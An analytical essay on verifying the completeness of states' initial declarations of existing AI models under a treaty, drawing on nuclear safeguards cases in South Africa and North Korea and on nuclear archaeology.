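# Declaring existing AI models when a treaty enters into force: can completeness be verified?

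## What a complete declaration of existing AI models would mean

When a treaty on advanced AI took effect, each party would probably have to submit an initial declaration listing the AI models it already held that fell under the new rules. The party might be a state, or a firm reporting through its government. Inspectors could ask to see the listed models and test them, but they would also need a way to check that no models were missing from the list.

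Nuclear inspectors have worked with opening lists of this kind since the 1970s. Most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the agreements that back up this promise require them to report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out the inspections. The first report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). Every later figure builds on that report, so anything it omits stays missing from the state's account until someone finds it by other means. Some states with very little material do not have to submit a first report under an old form of agreement, and the IAEA has told its members that this significantly affects its ability to draw a sound conclusion about those states.

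The distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one, drawn in nuclear safeguards, matters for AI. A declaration is correct if everything on it exists and is as described, and complete if nothing that belongs on it is missing. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an IAEA veteran recalls a long discussion in the early 1990s, in the office of its director general Hans Blix, about whether "correctness" implied "completeness". The group decided that it did not. Under the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, material counts as undeclared only if the state had a duty to declare it. Completeness therefore depends on the rule about what must be declared as well as on the declarer's honesty.

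An inspector can verify that a declaration is correct by checking each item on the list, but to test whether it is complete she needs evidence that does not come from the list. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. After discoveries in Iraq and trouble in North Korea, the IAEA's governing board affirmed from 1992 onwards that inspections had to give assurance of both correctness and completeness, but often they still cannot. According to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had given the agency the wider access it wants for checking completeness, and for 75 of them it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 it could vouch only for the declared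 material, because it had not finished evaluating whether there was undeclared material.

### The balance that works for uranium

Completeness is testable for uranium at all because uranium does not appear from nowhere or vanish. Inspectors use a material balance:

opening stock + production + imports − exports − losses = closing stock

Suppose that a plant begins the year with 100 kg of enriched uranium, makes 40 kg, receives 10 kg, ships 25 kg and loses 5 kg in waste. Its books then show 120 kg. If inspectors weigh the stock and find 112 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats such a gap as an estimate of how much material someone could have diverted, not as proof that anyone did. The gap should be zero at a site that holds countable items, but measurement error nearly always leaves one at a site that processes material in bulk. *Material Unaccounted For*, a US Department of Energy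 glossary entry, explains that the errors in the opening stock, increases, decreases and closing stock combine into an uncertainty for the whole balance. With four independent errors of 1 kg each, the combined error is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 kg. The 8 kg gap is four times that, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it.

In this form, the equation can only be used to check changes after the first day, because it takes the opening stock as given. To test the opening stock itself, inspectors have to start the balance at a time when the state had none. Everything the state holds must then have come from production or imports, and inspectors can estimate production from the raw material used.

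Natural uranium contains about 0.71 per cent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium weapon needs, and enrichment separates that isotope from the rest. Suppose a plant has used 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contained 7.1 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors who sample its waste drums find 3.0 kg of the isotope there. The other 4.1 kg must be somewhere, and it is enough for about 4.6 kg of weapons-grade uranium at a concentration of 90 per cent. A state that had declared 2 kg would have to explain the remaining 2.6 kg. IAEA inspectors made a similar reconstruction in South Africa. The operators there had kept 15 years of records, according to the veterans in PNNL's series.

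### Why the balance fails for model weights

A trained AI model is a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs become useful. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model without repeating the training. Developers measure the effort of training as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) it took. They also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages, so a single training run can produce many files.

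Developers usually keep working on a model after its training run ends. They put it through post-training, another, much cheaper round of training that can, for instance, turn a model that continues text into one that holds a conversation. They also make derived models from it by training it further for a special task, compressing it, merging it with another model, or training a new model to imitate its outputs. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Model Registries* that the name GPT-3 covered eight similar models when OpenAI published it, and that at least fifty could be grouped under it by the time they wrote.

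The largest of the original eight models had 175 billion weights. Stored in a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

The uranium equation does not work for such a file. A laboratory that begins the year with one copy of a model can make 99 more, using no feed material, producing no waste and consuming a trivial amount of electricity. Exports do not reduce the stock as they do with uranium, because a laboratory that sends its weights abroad still has them. Inspectors can confirm a loss by watching a technician delete a file, but this shows only that one copy is gone, and the other 99 may be in another building. Any closing stock is compatible with any set of records, so the balance can never show a gap.

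A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can help verify that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. An inspector who has the hash of a declared model can confirm that a file she is shown is the same one, without seeing the weights. She cannot use the hash to find a file that nobody has shown her. Even a search of every disc in the building for matching hashes would miss a copy with one digit altered, because any change to a file changes its hash.

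### What a list could leave out

AI development does consume something, namely computing time, and this makes some omissions much easier to detect than others.

Hiding a whole training run is the closest equivalent to hiding uranium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "large-scale" for development that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. Time a chip spends on one run is unavailable for another, so inspectors can compare the computing a laboratory's chips could have done against the work it has declared, and look for capacity that is unaccounted for. Outsiders can attempt a rough version of this calculation for OpenAI. Inspectors must know that the chips exist, and they must allow for experiments, failed runs and serving customers.

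An extra copy of a declared model leaves no remainder. For many purposes it also matters less, because inspectors who have tested the declared model know what the copy can do, and the copy gives the state no undeclared capability. But if the treaty requires the parties to delete a model or keep it under guard, an extra copy is itself a violation.

Derived models are harder to verify, since inspectors may know the original well and still be wrong about what someone has made from it. McKernon and colleagues point out that further training usually takes far less computing than the original run but can still have a disproportionate effect on behaviour. They cite BadLlama, which was made by training away the safeguards of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. A secret model of that kind could be more dangerous than any declared model, while the computing used to make it could fall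 within the error margin of the accounts. Baker and colleagues accept that their methods do not necessarily extend to small-scale computing, partly because checks that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from noise.

Finally, a state may hold a model that it bought, received from an ally or stole. Its own computing records could be complete and accurate yet show no sign of the model, because the training took place on another party's machines. Nuclear accounting partly solves this problem for lawful transfers. A site that receives material records the weight reported by the sender, then reports any difference from its own measurement, so there are two records to compare. A licensed transfer of weights could also leave records at both ends, but a state that stole a model would not report it, and the victim may not have noticed the theft. Open-weight models,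 which anyone may download, are simpler because a treaty could presume that every party has them and list each one once.

### Counting models instead of files

Because files are easy to copy, a workable declaration would count distinct models and ignore copies. No inspector could verify a count of copies, and it would constantly go out of date, because a developer who serves a model to many users loads its weights onto many machines. Each entry might identify the training run, its date and its training compute, give the hash of the final weights, and name any models derived from them.

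Somebody still has to decide when two models are distinct. The hash can't settle this, because rounding every weight slightly would change it while leaving the model's behaviour almost exactly the same. McKernon and colleagues, who designed their registry for national governments and not for a treaty between rivals, adapt a rule from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company register medicines together if they share an active ingredient and differ only in dose strength. A developer could likewise register a family of models, with full details only for the most capable member on each measure, such as size or training compute. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the family's previous best by, say, 20 per cent; otherwise the developer would only have to list its name. Every member would have to meet the requirements that apply to the most capable one,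 because developers would otherwise have a reason to put all their models in one family.

Under this way of counting, inspectors could not report how many copies of a model exist or where they are. They could not confirm that a party had destroyed a model, and would not notice if a copy moved from a guarded building to an unguarded one. The declaration would give little more than the names of minor derived models, even though a modification that takes little compute can matter more than one that takes a lot. These gaps would hardly be acceptable in a treaty meant to remove certain models from the world, but they probably would be in one meant to establish what each party is capable of.

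### How the threshold sets the length of the list

No treaty would require states to declare every model in existence, so the drafters must choose a threshold, and their choice can make a complete list many times longer or shorter. Suppose a laboratory has done four training runs. Run A used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the laboratory released the resulting model. Run B used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its model stayed in-house. Run C used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its model was released. Run D used only 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train a model on biological sequences, which also stayed in-house. The laboratory has made ten derived models from each run, which brings the total to 44, and has released three of those derived from A.

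| Rule for inclusion | Models on a complete list |
|---|---|
| Every distinct model | 44 |
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP, original models only | 2 |
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP, where derived models inherit the total of the original | 22 |
| The same, plus a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological data | 33 |
| Released to the public | 5 |
| Dangerous capability | Unknown until someone has tested all 44 |

McKernon and colleagues propose these two FLOP thresholds, among others, and they too would add later training to a model's original total. They chose their thresholds to exclude every model deployed before January 2024, and by their account no model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP by the middle of that year. If a treaty with only that threshold had entered into force then, a complete declaration would have listed no models. Laws can also exempt older models by date, as the EU AI Act partly does, but inspectors would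 then need some proof of a model's age.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight to nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later using 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would not have to declare the new model.

Release is the easiest criterion to check, because outsiders can see which models have been released, but it leaves out run B, the kind of model a rival government would worry about. Capability is the criterion closest to a treaty's purpose, but it depends on tests that McKernon and colleagues judged inadequate in 2024, and nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists.

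Baker and colleagues would call a declaration complete if it omitted no large computing cluster and no large-scale use of one. Parties to their scheme would also declare weights, training data, code and records of use, but completeness would not depend on counting stored models, because stored data take up far less physical space than the chips that produce them. A declaration would stay complete if someone copied a listed model onto a hidden disc, or stole a foreign one and left it there. It would become incomplete only if that model ran at scale without being declared. This definition suits a treaty that covers future activity, because inspectors can monitor clusters through features built into the chips, or through network taps and power sensors. But no inspector monitored the runs that produced the models existing when a treaty begins. For those models, the claim that no large run is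 missing has to rest on surviving records and on what the people who worked on the runs are willing to tell inspectors.

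## South Africa, 1991 to 1993: fifteen years of uranium production reconstructed

South Africa is the clearest case of inspectors testing an opening inventory by reconstructing the production behind it. The country had enriched uranium outside international inspection for some fifteen years, and had built six nuclear weapons, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991. That autumn it declared the uranium it held. Two years later the IAEA, relying mainly on old paper records, judged the declared amount to be consistent with what South Africa's plants could have made.

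Until 1991 the IAEA had inspected only three sites in South Africa: the SAFARI-1 research reactor, a laboratory for highly radioactive material, and the Koeberg power station. It could not inspect two enrichment plants near Pretoria. The Pilot Enrichment Plant made highly enriched uranium (HEU, meaning at least 20 per cent uranium-235) from January 1978 to November 1989, with interruptions. The larger Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant, whose start-up began in 1984, made low-enriched fuel for Koeberg. The state-owned Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) ran both plants. It also built the first nuclear weapon, and the state arms company, Armscor, built the other five.

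In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk gave the written order to dismantle the weapons. Technicians melted down the HEU and returned it to the AEC, and the last batch arrived during the night of 5 to 6 September 1991, according to Stumpf (1995). Stumpf headed the AEC and had chaired the committee that supervised the work. On 16 September South Africa signed a safeguards agreement that took effect at once. It submitted its initial report on 30 October, the last day the rules allowed.

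The report listed several hundred kilograms of HEU and did not mention weapons. South Africa had no duty to mention them, because the agreement covered the nuclear material and facilities it held at the time, and the weapons no longer existed. Kelley (2023) recalls in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that outside observers still concluded, correctly, that the HEU came from a weapons programme. Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff, took part in the later inspections.

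The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, had already asked the director general in September 1991 to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. Demetrius Perricos, who headed the inspection team, remembered in PNNL's recorded conversations that African governments pressed the question hardest.

### Registers, electricity and waste drums

South Africa first offered the team the pilot plant's operating records. The inspectors considered these insufficient and asked for more. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the AEC then provided accounting and operating records for both enrichment plants, data on the pilot plant's electricity use, and a history of all movements of nuclear material, including imports. It also provided the figures for unaccounted-for material that it had calculated each year for its own financial control.

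The team left out the reactors because the IAEA had inspected them since their construction. It traced the uranium through the remaining plants, from the natural uranium feed to the HEU, low-enriched uranium and depleted uranium they produced. The team had little trouble with the later stages. The HEU in the initial report matched the amount the pilot plant had sent to the plants that turned it into metal and fuel, and the low-enriched uranium also matched once the team added imports. The team found it much harder to establish whether the pilot plant had made more HEU than it had passed on.

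The inspectors calculated a material balance for uranium-235 and checked it against the plant's operating history. They had registers of feed and product, records of which enrichment stages had been running, and electricity data. Enrichment uses a lot of electricity, so secret production should show up as electricity use without matching output. The inspectors couldn't read every record, so they checked records at random for consistency and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. The records agreed with each other and with the declared output.

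But the electricity data went back only to 1980. The plant's first HEU campaign, which supplied the uranium for the first weapon, ran from January 1978 until an accident in August 1979. For those twenty months, the inspectors had no power consumption data to compare with the product registers.

Feed was another weak point, because South Africa could have made undeclared HEU from undeclared uranium. It had imported natural uranium as feed until 1979, and in 1981 it had bought low-enriched uranium for Koeberg's fuel. Low-enriched uranium would have been especially useful as secret feed, since much of the enrichment work is already done. The AEC withheld the shipping documents to protect its suppliers, so the team had to rely on the AEC's other records and on samples. It found no evidence in them that the imported low-enriched uranium had gone into the enrichment plants. South Africa also mined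 uranium on a large scale, and the agreement did not require it to include ore concentrate in the initial report.

Inspectors took many measurements of the enriched and depleted uranium. They also needed a rough estimate of the uranium in the waste, which was stored in thousands of drums on a hill where, by Perricos's account, there were cobras and pythons. For a properly random sample, they had to be able to reach every drum, including the last one in the last row, but they did not always do so.

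All of this assumed that the records were genuine. The AEC could in principle have written a false set in 1991. It did not let the originals leave the country, but it let the inspectors take some samples, which the IAEA passed to the FBI and to agencies in other countries. Their laboratories estimated the age of the writing from the ink and other features, and each separately told the IAEA that the dates were right. The inspector who had reconstructed the plant's operations from these papers, with hand calculators, had never doubted them. After a while he could recognise the habits of individual operators, and he did not think anyone could fake those.

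Dating the ink, which has no direct equivalent for computer files, rules out a forgery made for the inspectors but not a false entry made at the time. A false entry seems unlikely here, because the operators in 1978 kept records for their own managers and expected no inspection. Someone hiding HEU would also have had to make the false figure fit the feed register, the stage records and, after 1980, the electricity use.

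### Why the uranium-235 did not balance

In September 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium-235 balance of each enrichment plant and suggested that poor accounting for depleted uranium might be the cause. The AEC had measured its enriched product by the standards of the day, but it had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium left over from enrichment (tails) because the plant's managers considered it almost worthless.

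Figures in Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, make it possible to see how much this mattered. Thomas Cochran worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and took most of his data from public statements by the AEC. Over its lifetime the pilot plant produced 370,643 kg of tails. The natural uranium that went in contained 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and the tails contained 0.456 per cent on average, so every kilogram of tails had given up 2.55 grams of the isotope:

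370,643 kg × 0.00255 = about 945 kg of uranium-235 removed

That 945 kg should have been in the enriched products, in the plant's pipes or in its losses. But the AEC's figure for the tails had a standard error of 0.071 percentage points, or 0.71 grams per kilogram. Over the same mass, that error amounts to 263 kg of uranium-235. Doubling it to get a margin of error at roughly 95 per cent confidence gives 526 kg, the figure the AEC published.

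Better measurements would have required much more work. The operators had stored the tails in several hundred cylinders (Stumpf says more than 270, Cochran some 600), filling them in layers over many years while the uranium-235 content varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. Nobody had mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer reveals little about the others. By the same arithmetic, the tails held about 1,690 kg of uranium-235, far more than the HEU. A small percentage error in the figure for the tails therefore caused a large percentage error in the estimate of HEU.

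Neither of the IAEA's reports included the size of the gap. Cochran inferred that it was between 88 and 105 kg of uranium-235, with less HEU on hand than the balance predicted. That is well under half the standard error, so it was not evidence of concealment. But with such a large standard error, the balance could not have detected serious concealment either. If a simple weapon takes 60 kg of HEU at 90 per cent enrichment, as Cochran assumed, one standard error corresponded to enough uranium for nearly five weapons.

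The inspection team calculated a uranium-235 balance, but it could not settle how much HEU the plant had made, because almost all the material was in the tails. In PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, the team's inspector who handled the enrichment records overstates this by calling such a balance impossible. The AEC's own annual figures could not settle it either, because managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain equipment for an inventory and lacked instruments to measure the uranium held up inside it. The IAEA left those figures out of its evaluation.

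### What the inspectors were shown in 1992

Nevertheless, the first report concluded that the team had "found no evidence" that either South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of material was incomplete. The team had visited every location it asked to see, including two that the IAEA had chosen itself. Six months later, South Africa disclosed its weapons programme, which changed the significance of some of these places.

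One was Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert. The inspectors saw a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide, with a large concrete ramp on the floor. Their hosts told them the air force used it as a store and workshop. The team took environmental samples and found no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. South Africa never carried out a nuclear test, but it had drilled two test shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s. Stumpf mentions that workers put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987, and this was probably the building the inspectors entered.

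Another was Building 5000, at the AEC's main site. The AEC described it as its reactor development group's abandoned facility for experiments with nuclear chain reactions. Cochran thought the AEC had probably done its early weapons work there. The AEC also mentioned an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mosselbay, on the coast. The team saw no need to visit because nobody had built anything there, but it later learned that South Africa had considered using that reactor to make plutonium and tritium for weapons.

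De Klerk announced the former weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. Two of the inspectors were at the AEC that day on other business, and the next day they visited Armscor's weapons plant for the first time. Perricos was relieved. South Africa held far more HEU than SAFARI-1 could account for, and without the announcement the IAEA would have had to raise the matter itself. The 1992 report contains no hint of this suspicion.

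The announcement did not change the inventory. South Africa had misled the inspectors about the uranium's purpose but, as far as they could later establish, had declared all of it. A government could similarly declare every large AI training run while disguising the purpose of some.

### The second examination

Members of the team visited South Africa four more times after the first report. With AEC staff, they re-examined particular periods of the pilot plant's operation and the shutdowns between them. By 9 September 1993, the date of the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa*, this work had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the plant, and it was "reasonable to conclude" that the uranium-235 in the plant's products and tails was consistent with the feed.

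The IAEA did not publish the individual corrections, but one can see why start-ups and shutdowns mattered. A plant that is starting up discharges tails for some time before it delivers any product, because its equipment has to fill with enriched uranium. Cochran guessed that two such periods produced 15,000 kg of the tails, give or take half. Anyone who assumed that those tails had a matching product would expect about 38 kg of uranium-235 that the plant never delivered. In the 1979 accident, uranium hexafluoride, the gas in which the plant processed its uranium, reacted with the hydrogen carrier gas, and the plant lost a large amount of material that was neither product nor tails. Smaller chemical losses continued throughout the plant's life. The AEC gave the inspectors technical reports on these losses, which were specific to the plant's gas mixture and construction materials.

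The team then used the plant's operating records instead of the tails. An engineer can use records of which stages had run, for how long and under what conditions to calculate how much HEU the plant could have made. The inspectors examined many thousands of records for this purpose, and the AEC gave them copies of several thousand. They concluded that the amounts the plant could have produced were consistent with the amounts in the initial report.

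This check mattered most for completeness because it limited how much could be missing. If a plant could have made only about as much uranium as the state declared, it cannot have produced a large hidden stock as well. Similarly, the capacity of a laboratory's chips limits how much training it could have hidden. In South Africa the limit was approximate, and outsiders cannot tell how approximate because the IAEA gave no figures.

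Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, explains the improved result differently. In the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, he attributes it to the addition of previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. This is hard to reconcile with the 1993 report. The inspectors audited the transfers between the AEC and Armscor and found that Armscor had returned all the HEU before the safeguards agreement took effect. They also compared the plant's capacity with the original 1991 declaration, which already included that HEU. The 1993 account, written at the time, seems more reliable.

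### What was left of the weapons programme

De Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons documents on 17 March 1993, and officials finished destroying them on 23 March, the day before he spoke to parliament. They kept some papers that the inspectors could use. Records from the dismantling described each weapon's HEU in enough detail for the team to match it with the AEC's accounts. Log books listed the numbered parts of each finished weapon, and Perricos spent about four days in a vault comparing the lists with the surviving parts. Most of the papers were in Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived among Dutch speakers and could understand them.

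Nothing comparable existed for natural and depleted uranium. Armscor had used both in experimental devices, but neither it nor the AEC had recorded the transfers because they considered the material ordinary metal of little nuclear significance or financial value. The team verified the amount that Armscor had sent back but had no figure for the amount that Armscor had received. The IAEA wrote that it had no indication that substantial amounts were unaccounted for, but such an indication was unlikely without transfer records.

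This loss mattered less than a similar gap for HEU would have, because nobody can make a nuclear explosion from depleted uranium alone. But the AEC's priorities in the 1970s and 1980s determined what inspectors could verify in the 1990s. The AEC had kept careful accounts of the material it valued but neglected the tails, which were the main source of error in the reconstruction.

### An outside estimate

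South Africa would not reveal how much HEU it had, arguing that secrecy served non-proliferation. Cochran tried to work out the amount from the enrichment plant's tails. He took the total mass of tails and subtracted what the plant would have discharged while starting up or making fuel for SAFARI-1 and Koeberg. The remaining tails had to come from producing HEU for weapons, so he could use their mass to estimate how much of that HEU the plant had made.

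| Step in Cochran's estimate | Uranium-235 | Expressed as 90 per cent HEU |
|---|---|---|
| HEU production calculated from the tails | 755 ± 20 kg | 838 ± 22 kg |
| Inventory difference | 88 to 105 kg | 97 to 117 kg |
| HEU presumably declared to the IAEA | 659 ± 22 kg | 731 ± 24 kg |

He estimated that 731 kg was enough for twelve weapons like the Hiroshima bomb, twice as many as South Africa had built. The inventory difference was enough for another two. He thought a more advanced implosion design, which Armscor had begun to study, would need 12.5 kg of uranium-235 per weapon. The difference would then have been enough for seven or eight.

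Cochran inferred his range for the difference from a single remark by the AEC, that its 526 kg uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. That puts the discrepancy below 105 kg. He supposed that the AEC would have said "six times" if it could, which would put the discrepancy above 88 kg, though he conceded that it might be smaller. He relied largely on a talk that Stumpf gave in July 1993, so he may have been describing the discrepancy before the inspectors had finished correcting it.

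Cochran was trying to reproduce South Africa's own calculation, including any error in the tails, so his margin of 24 kg covers only the allowances he had to estimate. Given the physical uncertainty, he wrote, one could say only that the HEU should contain about 755 ± 526 kg of uranium-235. Even the 24 kg margin may be too small, because he assumed that the plant had spent eleven months making fuel for Koeberg, whereas Stumpf later gave the period as June to December 1986. Using seven months in Cochran's equations raises his total by roughly 50 kg.

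Cochran's work was therefore independent of the IAEA but not of the AEC, and it cannot confirm the declaration. It is useful because it shows what could still be true after a finding of consistency. The AEC claimed that the missing uranium-235 was in the tails. Cochran thought this possible, but noted that more accurate measurements might widen the gap as easily as close it. He urged the IAEA or the United States to accept South Africa's offer to have the tails measured again. The inspectors had operating records that he never saw, which is a good reason to trust their conclusion over his doubts, but it doesn't let anyone else check that conclusion.

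### The second plant and the years after 1993

The September 1993 report left the discrepancy at the Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant unresolved. The IAEA had given it lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in weapons without further enrichment. Inspectors were to work on the discrepancy alongside their regular visits. The AEC closed the plant on 31 March 1995 because it was too expensive to run.

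In its statement for 2010, nineteen years after South Africa's initial report, the IAEA concluded for the first time that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise adequately accounted for. Work on some of the HEU waste continued until 2012, according to Kelley, who regarded the mixed drums and contaminated filters as an accounting problem rather than a sign that the weapons programme might return.

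### A state that wanted to be believed

The General Conference had asked the IAEA to verify that the inventory was complete. The IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of incompleteness, and later that it was reasonable to conclude that the figures were consistent. Both statements are weaker than saying the inventory was complete, but the evidence could not have supported a stronger one. The uncertainties were too large to rule out a small amount of missing HEU. The inventory could also have omitted the output of an undiscovered plant, although by 1993 the inspectors had been to every place they asked to see and the IAEA had no information suggesting that such a plant existed.

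Even this much depended on records that South Africa could easily have thrown away. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years. If the AEC had held only the previous five years of records when it signed in September 1991, about two-thirds of the pilot plant's HEU production period would have been undocumented. Both the balance and the capacity calculation would have been impossible for those years.

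The other condition was access. South Africa gave the IAEA a standing invitation to go, in Stumpf's words, "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". But for the weapons inspections, the government barred the team from investigating foreign suppliers, some of whom might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, and from asking about the military systems that would have delivered the weapons. Kelley thought these limits reasonable and did not believe they had impeded the work.

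South Africa had strong reasons to cooperate. The Cold War threats it had cited for building the weapons had receded, and it wanted to end its isolation, above all in Africa. Still, Stumpf complained that the investigation had brought a great deal of unnecessary international pressure, which could have derailed it under other circumstances. He was also unapologetic that South Africa had kept quiet about its weapons for eighteen months, because the treaty had not required it to disclose them.

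It would be difficult to repeat the verification now. The team recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining weapons archive after three months to keep the designs from spreading, and Perricos described inspectors following trucks full of paper into the desert and burning it. The IAEA's files were supposed to preserve what the inspectors had learned. In the late 1990s the agency lost the files on the inspectors' day-to-day work, and Kelley reports that when some of them turned up in 2008, somebody shredded them.

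## North Korea and Syria: declarations contradicted by physical evidence

South Africa opened its records because it wanted inspectors to believe its inventory. North Korea and Syria helped inspectors far less, and physical evidence contradicted both countries' initial declarations. Inspectors then had much more trouble working out what a complete declaration would have contained.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. It submitted its initial report on 4 May, almost four weeks before the deadline. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea's foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, promised a visiting delegation that the IAEA could see anything it liked, even facilities missing from the report. Outsiders could not examine the report. Hansard (1992) records a British minister telling parliament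 that it referred to three reactors and that the IAEA was holding further details in confidence.

### One plutonium separation or several

Plutonium, the other main material for nuclear weapons, forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Operators dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, which leaves highly radioactive liquid waste. North Korea declared that it had run only one such separation campaign, in 1990, processing fuel from its small experimental reactor at Yongbyon in a nearly completed plant that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It showed inspectors the plutonium and waste that it said came from that campaign.

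Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. By July 1992 they could not reconcile the results with North Korea's declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The plutonium did not have the characteristics that the declared fuel should have given it, and it did not match the waste, although both had supposedly come from the same fuel.

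Tests of this kind rely on how isotopes form and decay. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains relative to plutonium-239, so the ratio of the two indicates how heavily the operators irradiated the fuel. A little plutonium always stays in the waste, and its ratio should match that of the plutonium the operators extracted. If it doesn't, at least some of the waste came from other fuel.

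Another ratio, that of americium-241 to plutonium-241, gives the date of the separation. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so any that an inspector finds in purified plutonium has built up since then. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three years about 16. If one sample shows 5 and another taken on the same day shows 16, the operators must have separated them about two years apart, unless they failed to remove all the americium the first time. The ratio does not depend on the size of the sample, so minute residues in the equipment may be enough to date the work even after operators have taken the plutonium away.

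For the same reason, the IAEA could not use such ratios to work out how much plutonium was missing. In January 1993 a team of senior officials told the North Koreans that their country might hold undeclared plutonium, in "grams or kilograms". Several kilograms could be enough for a weapon, but a few grams would not. The team also could not determine whether the extra material had come from the experimental reactor or from a separate research reactor.

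### The refused inspection

To estimate the quantity, inspectors needed to examine the rest of the waste, since an undeclared campaign would have left its own waste. According to a United Nations account of the dispute, American satellite images showed two structures that North Korea had not listed, both of a type usually used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, described one of the sites as "covered and landscaped" in a statement the agency published.

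IAEA officials had briefly visited the other site on 14 September 1992. They saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, and learned only later that it had a level below ground. North Korea would not let them return to take samples. It objected that both sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own analysis of earlier samples had cast doubt on the initial report, and that it could not then ignore other information. This was a strong answer, because the satellite images alone showed only two suspicious structures.

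Under the safeguards agreement, the IAEA may request a special inspection if it considers a state's information inadequate. The inspection can cover places outside the routine visits, but the agency needs the state's agreement to enter. If the state refuses and the matter is urgent, the IAEA's governing board can call on the state to comply without delay. The board can also find that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons, and report the state to the United Nations Security Council.

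The whole procedure took the IAEA less than eight weeks. Blix requested access to the two sites and to further records on 9 February 1993, and the board endorsed his request on 25 February. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found the country in non-compliance and decided to report it to the Security Council.

None of this got the inspectors into the buildings. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty before it took effect, but from then on claimed a "unique status" under the treaty. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea maintained that even the United States had accepted inspections limited to checking that nobody had diverted material since February 1993. Such inspections could not have tested the initial report, which concerned events before 1992.

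The fuel still in the experimental reactor could have helped answer that question. Rods near the centre of a reactor absorb more neutrons than rods at the edge. An inspector who knows where a rod has been can therefore compare its isotopes with the declared operating history and judge whether it has been there since the reactor started or replaced earlier fuel. The IAEA wanted to select rods and record their positions, but North Korea unloaded the reactor in May and June 1994 without allowing this. The rods survived, but without a reliable record of their positions they had lost most of their value as evidence.

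### Nuclear archaeology

Researchers have since tried to make such reconstructions less dependent on the state's help. Their work, called nuclear archaeology, infers past production from lasting traces in reactor parts, enrichment equipment and waste. It could matter for disarmament between the large nuclear powers as well as for small programmes. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (Connick, Hirst and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate by the International Panel on Fissile Materials that past production of weapon-usable uranium is uncertain by 120 tonnes in either direction. The paper gives a world total of more than 1,000 tonnes and does not attribute the uncertainty to any one state. It equates the uncertainty to 5,000 nuclear weapons, which works out at 24 kg each.

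An older proposal for enrichment plants relied on the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in the tails. The method works only if inspectors have all of the tails and nobody has blended them. Many past programmes cannot meet these conditions, and a state could also defeat the method by hiding some containers.

Connick and colleagues looked instead at the gaskets that can seal the joints between centrifuges and their pipes. These gaskets can be made of PTFE (Teflon). Uranium gas inside the pipe emits alpha particles, which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic and break its long molecules into shorter ones that crystallise more readily. After being melted, a damaged sample therefore gives off more heat as it cools than an undamaged one does, and a calorimeter can measure the difference.

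The damage also indicates how far the plant enriched the uranium. Most of the alpha particles come from uranium-234, a rare isotope that enrichment concentrates along with uranium-235. The researchers exposed PTFE to an ion beam at doses like those a gasket would receive while a plant made enough uranium for one weapon. They fitted a curve to the results and used it to predict the heat for three levels of enrichment.

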